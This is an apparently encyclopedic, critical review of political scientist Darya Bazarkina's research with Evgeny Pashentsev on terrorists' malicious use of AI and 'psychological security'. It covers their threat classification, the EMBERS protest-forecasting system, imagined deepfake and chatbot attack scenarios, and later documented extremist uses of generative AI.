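# Darya Bazarkina on malicious use of AI, terrorism and psychological security

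## Who Darya Bazarkina is and the ideas her work rests on

Darya Bazarkina is a Russian political scientist who studies terrorism, propaganda and the malicious use of artificial intelligence. She is a leading researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Europe in Moscow. Since 2019 she has argued that AI gives terrorists, criminals and governments new ways to frighten, deceive and divide people, and that the harm can spread from individual minds to relations between states. She has presented much of this argument jointly with Evgeny Pashentsev. Pashentsev, a historian by training, works at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry and coordinates the research group they both belong to.

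Bazarkina came to AI from public relations and the history of terrorism, not computer science. According to her Institute of Europe profile, her early posts were in public relations and journalism departments at Moscow universities. Her first book, from 2010, is about the Red Army Faction, a far-left group that carried out bombings, kidnappings and killings in West Germany. It covers the years 1971 to 1992, and its title includes the term "communication support", which she continued to use. Two monographs on the European Union's fight against terrorism followed in 2013 and 2014. Her 2017 dissertation at the Institute of Europe was for the degree of doctor of sciences, which ranks above the PhD in Russia.

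That same year she became a professor at RANEPA, the presidential academy for public administration, where she teaches Russian foreign policy against terrorism and "information and psychological security". From 2017 to 2020 she was also a senior researcher at St Petersburg State University's School of International Relations. Pashentsev held the same rank there in 2019, when their first joint article on AI appeared.

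### Terrorism and its audience

Bazarkina's dissertation is the best guide to how she thinks, because her later writing on AI reuses its model of an attack. Bazarkina (2017), *Роль коммуникационного обеспечения в антитеррористической деятельности Европейского Союза* ("The Role of Communication Support in the Counter-Terrorist Activity of the European Union"), covers the period from the attacks of 11 September 2001 to the first half of 2016. She starts from the fact that Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had far less military power than the states they fought. They often made up for this with communication, which brought them recruits and money and let them set the agenda for news media and governments.

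On this view, an attack has most of its political effect on people who were nowhere near it. Bazarkina lists the audiences: the authorities and security forces, public organisations, existing and potential terrorists, the "investors" who pay for attacks, protest movements, artists and writers, and the whole population. Each reacts differently, and the terrorists can use each reaction.

She draws on two Russian authors to describe how this happens. O. M. Nechiporenko, an analyst at a Russian anti-terrorist foundation, studied what happens to news of an attack as journalists and officials comment on it. The news becomes "toxic", able to cause panic and neurosis and pull a society apart, and it provokes the authorities and the public into a response. An imitation attack or a planted rumour can be enough to produce these effects.

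Pashentsev contributed the other half of the model, which he calls a communication control chain. This is a series of events or pseudo-events that influences the public, or a few key people, through the media and word of mouth. After an attack, political leaders typically interrupt their work, perhaps cutting short a foreign visit, and make statements. The emergency services tighten security, and the media report it. Critics then ask why the authorities failed to prevent the attack, so the standard crisis response ends up drawing attention to the state's weakness. More citizens may come to support military action, which exposes the country to further attacks. Some turn against immigrants, and Bazarkina points to assaults on people from the Middle East and on places of worship in EU countries. Pashentsev thinks terrorists mostly know the standard crisis response well and count on it.

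Bazarkina recommends that governments use "communication support", which she defines as measures that support an organisation's activity through communication, including its management decisions and the way information moves inside it and out to its audiences. Both terrorists and the agencies that fight them have communication support. She prefers the term to "propaganda" because propaganda works through words and images, while people also judge a government by what it does. She prefers it to "psychological warfare" because that is destructive by definition. She thinks censorship is a poor tool, since people get round it fairly easily and then trust the state less. In her view, agencies should give the public accurate information quickly, before people look for other sources.

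Official vocabulary matters to her for the same reason. She argues that when European agencies write of "jihadism" and "Islamism", they create a lasting association between Islam and violence, which lets terrorist recruiters present counter-terrorism as a war on Muslims. She therefore calls al-Qaeda and Islamic State "quasi-religious" and considers their economic and political side the first thing to assess.

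Her main hypothesis is that faults in how the EU drafted, coordinated and applied its communication strategy were one important reason why the "war on terror" failed to reduce the threat in the Union and polarised opinion there. To support it, she compares agency reports, laws, terrorist publications, press coverage, interviews and expert opinion across countries and over time. This method can show that a clumsy official message came before a hostile reaction, but it is much harder to separate the effect of the message from that of the Iraq war or the economic crisis. Bazarkina partly concedes this, since she holds that the structure of the agencies and the political and social setting shape the outcome at least as much as skill in propaganda or public relations. Her account is plausible as a description, but it is unclear how much of Europe's terrorism problem it explains.

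If an imitation attack or a rumour can start the chain, so can a convincing fake video, and the attacker needs no explosives. In *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security*, Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019) use historical analogies to forecast how attackers would exploit the psychological effect of sabotage and terrorism in a society that uses AI widely.

### Malicious use and psychological security

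Most of the later work relies on three terms. The simplest is malicious use of AI (MUAI), which Pashentsev (2021) defines in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* as "an intentional antisocial action, whether in explicit or implicit form". His list of possible culprits includes individual criminals, terrorists, neo-fascists, companies, media and corrupt elements in government. The word "intentional" excludes accidents and harm that an AI system might do without anyone wishing it. The word "antisocial" is harder to apply because Pashentsev offers no test for it, so two hostile governments could each call the other's information policy antisocial.

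Bazarkina and Pashentsev trace the idea of "psychological security" to the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, who held that once people have met their basic physical needs, they next need security, meaning protection, stability, good health and confidence about the future. They add a 1998 definition by the Russian researcher G. V. Grachev, for whom psychological security is the protection of the individual, group and public psyche from information that causes "dysfunctional social processes". Maslow was describing a need that a person feels, while Grachev was describing a condition that an outside observer would have to judge. Somebody who believes a comforting lie may therefore be secure in Maslow's sense but not in Grachev's. The joint article presents both ideas but does not settle which one a researcher should measure.

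Bazarkina and Pashentsev then extend the idea to relations between states. They reported finding no study that defined international psychological security (IPS), so they defined it themselves as "protection of international relations from negative information and psychological influences". These influences include deliberate efforts by states, non-state groups and supranational bodies to destabilise the international situation for competitive advantage. Such destabilisation may be local or global, brief or lasting, open or hidden.

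Both authors share credit for this definition. Pashentsev repeated it almost word for word, under his name alone, in his introduction to *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024), a report by the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting. Brazil, Russia, India and China founded the BRICS association and held its first summit in 2009. South Africa joined a year later, and more countries have joined since.

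The definition is very broad. The 2019 article treats economic sanctions as partly psychological, because a government that imposes them wants to wear down the other side's will to resist as well as its economy. That is fair, but most hostile acts between states have a psychological aim, and so do many friendly ones, so the definition depends heavily on the word "negative". The article reserves "psychological warfare" for something narrower, a direct though often concealed attack on the enemy's public consciousness that seeks victory without bloodshed.

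### The three levels of threat

The group's best-known tool is a three-level classification of AI-related threats to psychological security. In their joint writing, the pair credit it to Pashentsev, who set it out in 2020 in a chapter on AI and terrorism in a volume Bazarkina co-edited. He restated it, level by level, in his introduction to the 2024 BRICS report.

At the first level, the harm comes from a false picture of AI that somebody spreads for political or economic gain, rather than from an attack that uses AI. Horror stories about robots that take every job and enslave workers may cause social tension and slow the adoption of useful systems. Inflated hopes can also do harm, by misleading the public and the authorities and pushing up the value of technology companies until the market collapses.

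The second level covers malicious uses of AI whose main aim is not to influence people's minds, though they cause fear as a side effect. Pashentsev's examples include drone attacks, cyberattacks on vulnerable infrastructure, turning commercial AI systems to harmful ends, and interfering with an organisation's decisions.

At the third level, the purpose is psychological damage. This level includes deepfakes made to ruin a reputation or start a panic, and automated accounts that push a false story. Deepfakes are video, images or sound that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Pashentsev ranks this level highest because he thinks antisocial groups could in time use it to influence or even control public consciousness. He argues that reliable psychological control over an enemy would make the other two levels merely auxiliary.

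Bazarkina and Pashentsev illustrate the boundary between the second and third levels with a bank robbery. If thieves use AI to steal a large sum, the attack is second-level. Customers panic when they learn that their money is gone, but the thieves were after the money. If the thieves also use AI to run a broad information campaign around the theft, the threat rises to the third level. The International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting report gives the same example with terrorists and a drone. The scheme closely follows the dissertation, since the level depends on what the attackers do to influence the audience, even when the physical act is the same.

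It also shows that aims are hard to establish, because an investigator can see a theft and count the posts about it but has to infer the motive. A criminal who boasts online may want publicity or may just be boasting. The numbering of the levels is also slightly misleading, because it ranks threats by purpose rather than damage. Pashentsev accepts that the first two levels could be catastrophic for humankind, citing a third world war.

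The first level is the weakest part. It belongs to a classification of malicious use of AI, yet as described it involves no use of AI. More seriously, it can lead readers to treat worry about AI as the product of a campaign. Under this heading, the 2024 introduction cites a Pew Research Center survey from August 2023 in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 38% the previous December. The figures show that concern rose, but not that anyone manufactured it, and a few lines later Pashentsev himself suggests another cause, the collapse of trust in major institutions. Identifying a first-level threat requires evidence that a person or organisation knowingly spread a falsehood, which opinion polls cannot provide.

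### Research MUAI and its institutions

Pashentsev dates this line of study to November 2018, when he spoke on AI and psychological security at a round table in the Russian Foreign Ministry. In 2019 he and colleagues founded Research MUAI, a group that brought together researchers from seven countries. He coordinates it, and Bazarkina is a member. By the end of 2021, according to Pashentsev, its members had published more than 40 articles in indexed international journals.

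In an early paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Psychological Security*, Averkin, Bazarkina and colleagues (2019) proposed software to support decisions in psychological warfare. It would combine neural networks with fuzzy cognitive maps, diagrams of causes and effects whose links carry graded weights. They called for mathematical models of such decisions and for training on data from the internet. Bazarkina's writing since then has mostly been political analysis of cases and scenarios.

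The group publishes much of its work through the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting (ICSPSC), an association of researchers and consultants founded in March 2002. Pashentsev directs the center, and Bazarkina coordinates its research on communication management and strategic communication. The center also published her books of 2010, 2013 and 2014. The group's other base is the Diplomatic Academy, which employs Pashentsev and has hosted seminars on the malicious use of AI for young researchers. Bazarkina edited the seminar proceedings, which ICSPSC published in 2021 and 2022.

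Two state bodies, the Russian Foundation for Basic Research and the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences, jointly funded part of the research, a project on Northeast Asia in which Bazarkina took part. Pashentsev surveyed nineteen experts from ten countries for the project, and Bazarkina was one of five colleagues who helped him build the pool of candidates. A second round in 2022 surveyed twenty-five experts from twelve countries, according to his report for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. The answers are a useful record of what a chosen circle of specialists feared, but they can't measure the threat because the experts were too few and their selection was too close to the group.

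Government funding and affiliation with a foreign ministry's academy matter to a reader who wants to know how many people have reached a conclusion independently, though they don't make an argument wrong. Pashentsev coordinates the group, directs the centre that publishes many of its reports and wrote the classification on which those reports rest. An ICSPSC report that agrees with an article by Bazarkina and Pashentsev is therefore not independent confirmation of it. The 2024 report has ten contributors, and Bazarkina co-wrote five of its ten country chapters with Pashentsev.

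### The Palgrave Handbook

The group's largest publication, *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023), came from a publisher outside this circle. Palgrave Macmillan published it in June 2023, with Pashentsev as sole editor. It has 704 pages and 23 contributors from 11 countries in Asia, Europe and North America. The Diplomatic Academy of the MFA of Russia (2023) announced it as the first comprehensive study of its subject. That is true only if the subject is psychological security as the group uses the term, because Western researchers, whom the group cites, had been classifying malicious uses of AI since at least 2018.

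The 25 chapters of *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* fall into four parts: methods such as deepfakes and agenda setting, areas such as election campaigns and terrorism, countries and regions, and future risks. Pashentsev wrote seven chapters alone, including the introduction, the conclusion and the chapter on how to classify threats, and co-wrote four more. Bazarkina contributed to five, according to the table of contents.

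| Chapter | Subject | Bazarkina's co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Current and future malicious use of AI by terrorists: psychological aspects | none |
| 12 | Risks to psychological security in BRICS countries | Pashentsev |
| 13 | Threats and current practice in China | Mikhalevich, Pashentsev, Matyashova |
| 16 | Current and potential threats in Japan | Kolotaev, Pashentsev, Matyashova |
| 20 | Threats to psychological security in Latin America | Pashentsev |

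Chapter 10 is the only one Bazarkina wrote alone, and it returns to the subject of her dissertation. The table of contents does not show which parts of the four regional chapters are hers and which are Pashentsev's.

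## The 2019 article: how terrorists might use AI to destabilise societies

Bazarkina and Pashentsev published *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs* in March 2019, and their later studies return to many of its ideas. They hypothesise that malicious use of AI raises threats to international psychological security to a "qualitatively new level", which society needs to assess and respond to. Their main example of an aggressor is international terrorism.

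They describe their approach as a system analysis of AI's role in security. They used case analysis to assess individual malicious uses, and scenario analysis to imagine how an attack would unfold and how people would react. They drew on government and security-agency reports, statistics, opinion polls, press coverage and other people's research, but collected no data of their own. The argument therefore rests on a list of threats and two invented attacks.

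Before listing the threats, the authors classify malicious uses of AI by how far they have been realised: those already in practice, those possible with existing technology but not yet tried, those that depend on future research, and those nobody has identified. They add simpler scales for reach (local, regional or global), damage (from insignificant to catastrophic), speed (slow, fast or rapid) and openness (open or hidden).

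The first classification is useful because it requires a writer to say whether a harm has already happened. The authors don't apply it to their own list, which is very mixed. Pornographic deepfakes of film stars were current practice in 2019. DeepLocker, a program that IBM researchers built to show how malware could hide its purpose until it reached a chosen victim, was an existing capability. The authors also imagine "synthetic information products" that would make large numbers of people depressed and then prompt them to perform particular actions. They took this idea from a Russian book on AI and crime and offer no evidence that anyone could build such products. The other scales have no thresholds, so one analyst could call an attack "significant" and another could call the same attack "major".

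### The threats and where they came from

Several of the threats are physical attacks with psychological consequences. Terrorists might seize control of a large city's automated transport, causing deaths and a panic that would help them with their next attack. They might use commercial drones or driverless vehicles to deliver explosives or cause crashes, and media coverage would spread the fear, especially if celebrities were among the dead. The authors also fear attacks launched from far away, such as nuclear devices going off simultaneously in several countries. AI would contribute little to such an attack, since the hard part is obtaining the devices.

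Other threats act on the mind directly. The authors think deepfakes could set off financial panic, a trade war or armed conflict, and they mention a possible fake video of Israel's prime minister discussing a takeover of the Al-Aqsa mosque. They consider it just as dangerous that people might stop trusting genuine recordings. They also discuss how the chip company Nvidia had recently generated realistic faces of people who don't exist. Somebody could use the technique to invent a celebrity's illegitimate child, with a face that resembles the celebrity's.

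Their discussion of bots, or automated accounts, relies on the principle of agenda setting, which holds that the more often people see something, the more important they think it is. Terrorists could exploit the damage that bots do to politicians' reputations to win supporters or organise assassinations. To show the scale, the authors say that bots produced over half of all online traffic in 2016. This figure is a poor guide to political influence because it includes traffic from harmless programs, such as those that index pages for search engines.

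Much of this list comes from a Western source that the article cites, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018). That report followed a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and surveyed the dangers they expected within about five years. The article's entries on commercial systems and on distant attacks repeat the report's wording almost exactly, with page references. Its opening is also very close to the report's summary, but has no reference. Both texts begin by saying that AI capabilities are "growing at an unprecedented rate", give machine translation and medicine as examples of benefits, and then note that misuse has received less attention.

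The article borrows from Brundage and colleagues but leaves out the most useful part, their explanation of why AI would change attacks. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and copies of it can repeat the task many times. Attackers used to choose between a few carefully tailored attacks and many crude ones, and AI weakens that trade-off. It also lets them stay anonymous and at a distance from their victims. Readers can use this reasoning to work out which attacks should become more common. Bazarkina and Pashentsev mention falling costs and greater speed, but they mostly list dangers.

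Bazarkina and Pashentsev add their own interest in what happens after an attack. In one of the Oxford scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister, and the story ends with the police out of leads. The two researchers would want to know who claims responsibility, whom the public believes and whether the government blames another country. Brundage and colleagues themselves give a reason to take these questions seriously, since they expect protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

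### Prognostic weapons and EMBERS

The article's most distinctive idea is the "prognostic weapon". Bazarkina and Pashentsev use this term for predictive analytics, based on AI and large amounts of data, that lets someone act now to change the future in their own interests and against the "objective interests of the target". Their example is EMBERS, a system for forecasting protests, disease outbreaks and election results. American universities and companies built it with money from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community.

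EMBERS combined five models to forecast protests. One searched news, blogs, Twitter and Facebook for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Another was a statistical regression that used exchange rates, daily counts of protest-related words and the number of people hiding their location online. The system merged the models' predictions into alerts, each with a date, a city, the group likely to protest, the reason and a probability. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues write in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) that the system emailed the alerts to IARPA as it produced them, and that a separate organisation, MITRE, scored them against protests reported in newspapers.

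Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe the system's size fairly, at about five million messages a day. Its developers, Doyle, Katz and colleagues, give 4.6 million in *The EMBERS Architecture for Streaming Predictive Analytics*. Its forecasts were also good. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports results for ten Latin American countries. By the 36th month, alerts came an average of 9.76 days before the news reports. About 87% of them matched a real event, and they covered 79% of the events on MITRE's list.

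We can learn more about EMBERS's value to a terrorist from its failures. It missed the start of Brazil's huge protests in June 2013, although it caught their later growth. During that wave, about 68% of its alerts came from the model that looks for announced protests. It also missed the scale of Mexico's protests on 1 December 2014, possibly because it couldn't read the date in the protesters' hashtag. Muthiah and colleagues explain that the largest protests are usually planned and organisers have to publicise the time and place. They doubt that anyone can forecast the start of truly unforeseen events.

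A terrorist group that wants to know when a crowd will gather can therefore often read the same announcements, so it would gain little from building its own EMBERS. The project ran from 2012 to 2016, and Discovery Analytics Center's *Network Science* puts the IARPA contract at over $22 million. A government watching ten countries at once would gain much more from such a system.

The article also doesn't justify calling EMBERS a weapon. The system predicted protests but could not start or stop them, and the article cites no case in which anyone used its forecasts against a population. The risk is still real, and Muthiah and colleagues accept that both democratic and non-democratic governments could abuse such systems. They add that better information about what citizens want might help some dictatorships negotiate their way to democracy.

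The example may partly reflect a Russian worry that has little to do with terrorism. "Prognostic weapons" appears again among the keywords of an August 2019 paper by Averkin and colleagues, which lists the strategists of "colour revolutions" alongside terrorists and criminals as practitioners of psychological warfare. Colour revolutions are popular uprisings like those that brought down several post-Soviet governments, and Russian officials often blame them on the West. To someone who shares that view, an American intelligence project that forecasts protests looks like preparation for causing them.

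### Two imagined attacks

In the chatbot scenario, terrorists use sentiment analysis, which detects opinions and emotions in text, to choose victims from what people reveal online. A chatbot posing as someone with similar politics invites each victim to a fake event, where the terrorists kidnap or kill them. AI lets the group find many victims quickly and strike in several places at once. Bazarkina and Pashentsev expect the claims of responsibility to undermine confidence in the government, provoke mass unrest and attract recruits. In a variant, the terrorists claim the killings in the name of allied governments, perhaps with deepfakes. Leaders of the attacked countries have no time to check the claims and may respond with military force.

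In the forecasting scenario, a terrorist group obtains a system like EMBERS and carries out mass killings during predicted protests in a country with strong religious feeling or sectarian tension. Bots then spread false accounts of who was responsible. The terrorists may pose as a liberation movement and accuse the government, or forge messages in which the government or a religious organisation claims the killings as just punishment. The authors think this could lead a large part of the population to side with the terrorists. If the messages blame a foreign state, unrest and recruitment could spread to that state's allies.

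Both stories follow the sequence from Bazarkina's dissertation, in which the official reaction to an attack produces much of the effect the terrorists want. They also depend heavily on the condition of the society under attack. The authors list rivalry between states, economic crisis, distrust of parties and institutions, and fear of losing jobs to machines as factors that make a crisis harder to contain. A government that most citizens trust could deny a forged message and expect to be believed, but where nobody trusts the government, a crude rumour might be as effective as a deepfake.

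### Preventive measures and civil rights

The authors propose certificates for public events as a defence against the chatbot attack. Security services would use AI to check the time, venue, number of participants and organisers' identities, and anyone with an invitation could look up whether the event had a certificate. Bazarkina supports the idea in *AI Technology May Threaten Int’l Psychological Security*, the Iranian news agency Tasnim's report on the research. She also wants to teach people to be wary of long-distance communication with anyone they have never met.

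The advice is sensible and would take few resources to follow, but the certificates are risky. Whoever issues them decides which gatherings count as genuine, and a government could withhold them from its opponents. It would also hold a list of everyone who organises a political meeting. Bazarkina recognises that experts would have to protect the database. If they failed, a forged certificate would make a false event more convincing than it would be without the scheme.

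The authors also suggest using AI to track people's movements in potentially dangerous areas, or unusual departures from their everyday routes. They say the monitoring should not be "active" while nothing threatens the people concerned, in order to respect democratic rights and personal freedoms. This safeguard restricts when the authorities may intervene, but it doesn't restrict data collection. To detect that somebody has left their usual route, a system must already have a record of that route. False alarms would be another problem. If the system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, a city of five million would have 5,000 false alarms a day.

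Brundage and colleagues treat this kind of monitoring as a threat in itself. In one of their scenarios, a man complains about the government online and buys materials for a protest. A police officer then comes to his workplace because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. Bazarkina and Pashentsev recognise the general danger, and call it "completely unacceptable" to improve methods of managing perception for the benefit of corrupt elites, whether in an open dictatorship or behind a democratic façade. But they propose no court, regulator or other independent body to prevent this.

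Their answer to the forecasting attack is better. They want states and international bodies to use forecasts to find tensions early and reduce them through social and economic policy, including long-term projects that bring together people of different religions. They also want governments to explain the economic and political aims of terrorist organisations. Muthiah and colleagues make a similar case for EMBERS, arguing that protesters may cancel a demonstration if the government deals with their grievance in time. But the police could use the same forecast to decide whom to arrest beforehand, so the benefit depends on who receives it.

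The authors also propose using AI to make anti-terrorist messages more attractive and sometimes shocking, with vivid images of atrocities. This is hard to reconcile with Bazarkina's earlier advice that agencies should win trust with prompt and accurate information. If the public learned that AI had generated official images of an atrocity, terrorists could more easily dismiss the real ones. The authors also want special national and international research centres that bring technical specialists and social scientists together.

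### General AI and superintelligence

In 2019 Bazarkina and Pashentsev wrote that the only AI in existence was "narrow" AI, which performs a single task such as playing chess or forecasting sales. That is no longer true. As of December 2026, persuasive chatbots like the one in their scenario are ordinary products. A single general-purpose model can hold a conversation, write software and prove new theorems, and AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

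They look ahead to general AI, which would match human intelligence, and to superintelligence, which would far exceed it. They cite a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans within 45 years. They consider the move from general AI to superintelligence a real possibility but not a certainty.

The authors think it matters a great deal who builds general AI, because its makers will be particular people who may work in a laboratory controlled by "anti-social, reactionary or militaristic circles". Yet they also hold that neither such a group nor humanity as a whole could control the rapid development of general AI into superintelligence. If that is right, such a group would lose control of its AI like anyone else, and its intentions would matter only to the extent that they had already shaped the system. The authors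 don't say how much those intentions would shape it.

They also consider the possibility that AI becomes very powerful but acts only on human command. The outcome would then depend on who gave the commands, and their usual concern with malicious groups would apply in full. They also suggest that a general AI, as a product of human civilisation, might refuse to tolerate pollution or the threat of world war. They don't say what it would do about either, so it is unclear whether this is reassuring.

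### Whether scenarios can confirm the hypothesis

Bazarkina and Pashentsev conclude that their study "confirms" their hypothesis, but their scenarios can't do that. They decided how the victims, the public and the governments in the scenarios would behave, so they assumed the harmful outcome from the start. They also never say what would count as a "qualitatively new level", so it is hard to imagine a result that would have counted against the hypothesis.

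A comparison with attacks that don't use AI would have helped, because people have long lured victims to false meetings and issued false claims of responsibility. The authors argue that AI mainly adds scale and speed, with more victims, simultaneous attacks and less time for leaders to think. They accept that people's basic reactions to a crisis remain largely the same. A large enough increase in speed could still amount to a new kind of threat, for instance if forged messages spread faster than any government could check them. But to show that, the authors would have needed to compare how fast such messages spread with how fast governments can check them.

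Detailed scenarios can also seem more probable than they are, because each step sounds reasonable. In the forecasting attack, the group has to obtain a forecast, the forecast has to be right, the killings have to succeed, people have to believe the false claims, and their reaction has to be violent. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five happening would be about 17%.

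There is a good case for using scenarios, because nobody can collect statistics on attacks that haven't happened, and a government that waits for them will prepare too late. A scenario can expose a weakness, such as the lack of any quick way to disprove a forged claim of responsibility, even if the attack is unlikely. Brundage and colleagues use scenarios for a similar purpose and say that theirs are not "definitive forecasts". Read this way, the 2019 article shows that certain attacks are conceivable and worth preparing for. Bazarkina's earlier research on real terrorist attacks gives some support to the article's account of how the public and governments react, but what it says about AI's contribution was largely conjecture.

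Pashentsev was more cautious in his 2021 report, which listed eight advantages that AI could give to psychological operations. From what he called a "rather approximate" reading of open sources, he judged that only two already existed: the volume of information and the speed of producing and spreading it. He considered the other six, including believability, emotional impact and predictive analytics, to be still in development. Most of what the forecasting attack requires is among those six.

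## Her studies of terrorists' use of AI, and how they compare with the evidence

The attacks in the 2019 article were imaginary. In her own work since then, Bazarkina has looked more closely at how terrorists use new technology. She wrote a conference paper and a book chapter on the subject in 2020, and a chapter for *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* in 2023. Her fullest account is in her 2024 monograph, *Коммуникационное обеспечение антитеррористической деятельности Европейского союза в XXI веке* ("Communication Support for the European Union's Counter-Terrorist Activity in the 21st Century"), which updates her dissertation and adds material on AI.

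Her argument has changed little since 2020. She reasons that terrorists already use drones, encryption and tools for monitoring social media, so they will use AI too once it is cheap and easy to obtain. She supports this with records of terrorists' actions, readings of their propaganda about technology, and forecasts. The records need the most checking because many have little to do with AI.

### A jihadist magazine and its science fiction

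Bazarkina's most original research is on *Kybernetiq*, a German-language magazine that taught jihadists about encryption and computer security. Its anonymous editors published three issues between December 2015 and December 2017. The Bavarian office of Germany's domestic intelligence service thought they were closer to al-Qaeda than to Islamic State, while the Saxon office linked the magazine to no particular organisation. An earlier study had dealt mainly with the magazine's technical advice, but Bazarkina studied its propaganda, especially *Die Einheit* ("Unity"), a novel that the editors serialised at the end of each issue.

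The novel is set in a future Middle East of warring states. Its heroes are mujahideen with heat-sensing contact lenses, combat robots and remote-controlled cyborg spiders. Their main enemy is Iran, ruled by an AI called Ayatollah Khomeini the Second. The AI has used weapons of mass destruction, and it keeps the people's trust with idols that secretly spray a medicine against the weapons' effects. In the story, AI is a kind of idolatry, but the heroes' answer is to build a "counter-AI" of their own. In the magazine's first issue, the editors complained that Muslims had come to seem backward and urged them to learn to use technology responsibly. The magazine also linked to material on real inventions, including deepfakes and a $220 kit for steering a live cockroach.

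Bazarkina concludes that the editors wanted educated recruits, who would be unimpressed by ordinary calls to obey a leader. She considers two groups to be at risk, young people who write software or modify computer games and a wider public that enjoys science fiction and follows politics. She expects few established IT professionals to join, because pay matters most to them and terrorists use propaganda to recruit cheaply.

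The study shows jihadists trying to make advanced technology acceptable to religious readers. This makes it more useful as evidence of their attitudes than of their use of AI, which the three magazine issues do not show. The issues can show whom the editors hoped to reach, but not how many people read the magazine or whether anyone joined.

### Drones, bots and programmers

In the monograph, Bazarkina treats AI mainly as a tool for social engineering. In computer security, the term means manipulating people into doing something or giving away confidential information, such as a password. She prefers a wider definition that includes making people believe false public information, so terrorist propaganda and recruitment also count.

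Most of the cases she cites involved little or no AI. Islamic State supporters tried to buy drones in Denmark and send them to Iraq and Syria, but Bazarkina says these drones carried no AI. She also mentions a "swarm" of drones that attacked a Russian base in Syria in 2018, but gives no evidence that AI coordinated it. Terrorists' encrypted messages, cryptocurrency payments and phishing emails depend on ordinary software. American far-right activists also used ordinary software when they sent anti-fascists a malicious link to find out their computers' addresses.

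Bazarkina's best example of terrorists' use of AI is their bots. In 2015, Islamic State created thousands of them on Twitter to spread propaganda, raise money and drown out opponents. On Telegram, jihadist bots gave users access to speeches by al-Qaeda's leaders, answered questions about travelling to Syria and signed people up for courses in bomb-making. Neo-Nazis later used similar bots to advertise marches and share the personal details of people they wanted to attack. These cases, which come mostly from the monitoring organisation MEMRI, are good evidence that terrorists automate their communication. But they are weak evidence that terrorists use AI, because a bot that recognises a keyword and sends a prepared reply doesn't need machine learning.

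Bazarkina also relies on job advertisements. In May 2021, Islamic State supporters asked for programmers who knew PHP, Python, HTML, CSS and JavaScript, which she takes as an indirect sign of interest in AI. Python is common in AI research, but the list as a whole suggests that the supporters wanted someone to build a website. She acknowledges that there are no systematic public data on how many IT specialists terrorists have recruited.

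The advertisement is the latest dated case in the monograph's account of AI. The book came out in 2024, but that account leaves out ChatGPT, which had by then been public for more than a year.

### What she expected AI to change

Her most detailed forecast is about recruitment. A human recruiter has to spend time getting to know each target, asking about family and work, before promising whatever the person lacks, such as a happy marriage or recognition. Bazarkina expects AI to save much of this time. Software could work out a person's habits and weaknesses from their posts, and facial recognition could find photographs of them that don't give their name. Deepfakes could then give the recruiter a face and voice to suit each target, so one recruiter could play several characters at once.

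She also thinks that remote attacks could change the terrorists' message. If attackers survive, there may be fewer suicide bombers, and propagandists could replace the image of the martyr with that of an attack certain to succeed. This might attract people who had been hesitating. Attackers who leave decisions to a machine may also feel less responsible for the deaths.

Bazarkina doesn't expect every movement to adopt AI. She thinks the far left are becoming "Luddites", and that far-right and quasi-religious groups have more money and more hidden contacts in government and technology companies. In a 2024 article on far-left and anarchist terrorism, she cites research on Italian anarchists who have grown more hostile to modern technology since the 2010s, although they use the internet heavily.

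This distinction is helpful, and it limits how much terrorist activity can be explained by AI. According to the Europol figures in her monograph, the far left and anarchists, whom Bazarkina considers least interested in AI, accounted for 18 attacks in the EU in 2022, more than any other movement. Far-right and quasi-religious terrorists together accounted for 10. Far-left attacks are mostly on property and kill fewer people, so the numbers don't measure danger.

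By 2025 Bazarkina had turned to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound and video. She used Europol reports and media coverage for *Right-Wing Terrorism in the European Union* (2025). In the abstract, she finds that right-wing attacks have become rarer and less deadly while the movement's social base has grown. She expects right-wing terrorist propagandists to use generative AI more and more often.

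### What extremists have done with AI

United Nations researchers also had few cases to work with at first. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), which Bazarkina cites, is a joint report by the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI) and its counter-terrorism centre (UNCCT). It relied mainly on public sources and added three fictional scenarios. In February 2021 the researchers polled 27 specialists on whether terrorists would use AI maliciously. Twelve thought it "very likely", 15 "somewhat likely" and none "unlikely". These answers are forecasts made before ChatGPT existed, rather than evidence that terrorists were using AI.

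Real cases began to appear once the public had chatbots and image generators. In *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (2024), David Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, described terrorists' experiments with AI as "relatively limited". He listed posters from a media group aligned with al-Qaeda, memes on a far-right Telegram channel and an Islamic State supporter's transcription and translation of a speech. He also cited a 2023 study of the British far right, whose members mostly complained that chatbots were "woke" and showed no sustained interest in using them.

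In 2025 James Stevenson described several more cases for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian added others in 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| Date | Case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | A user of an Islamic State chat server claims to have asked ChatGPT how to "establish the Caliphate" | CREST |
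| After March 2024 | Islamic State's Khorasan branch makes deepfake news bulletins after the Crocus City Hall attack near Moscow | CSIS |
| May 2024 | A synthetic newsreader reports on an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan | CSIS |
| July 2024 | An anti-Muslim AI image posted within three hours of the Southport murders in England gets about 900,000 views | CREST |
| March 2025 | A pro-Islamic State account posts a video in which an AI avatar explains how to make a bomb | CREST |
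| November 2025 | A bombing in Delhi; investigators later allege that the main accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about explosives | CSIS |

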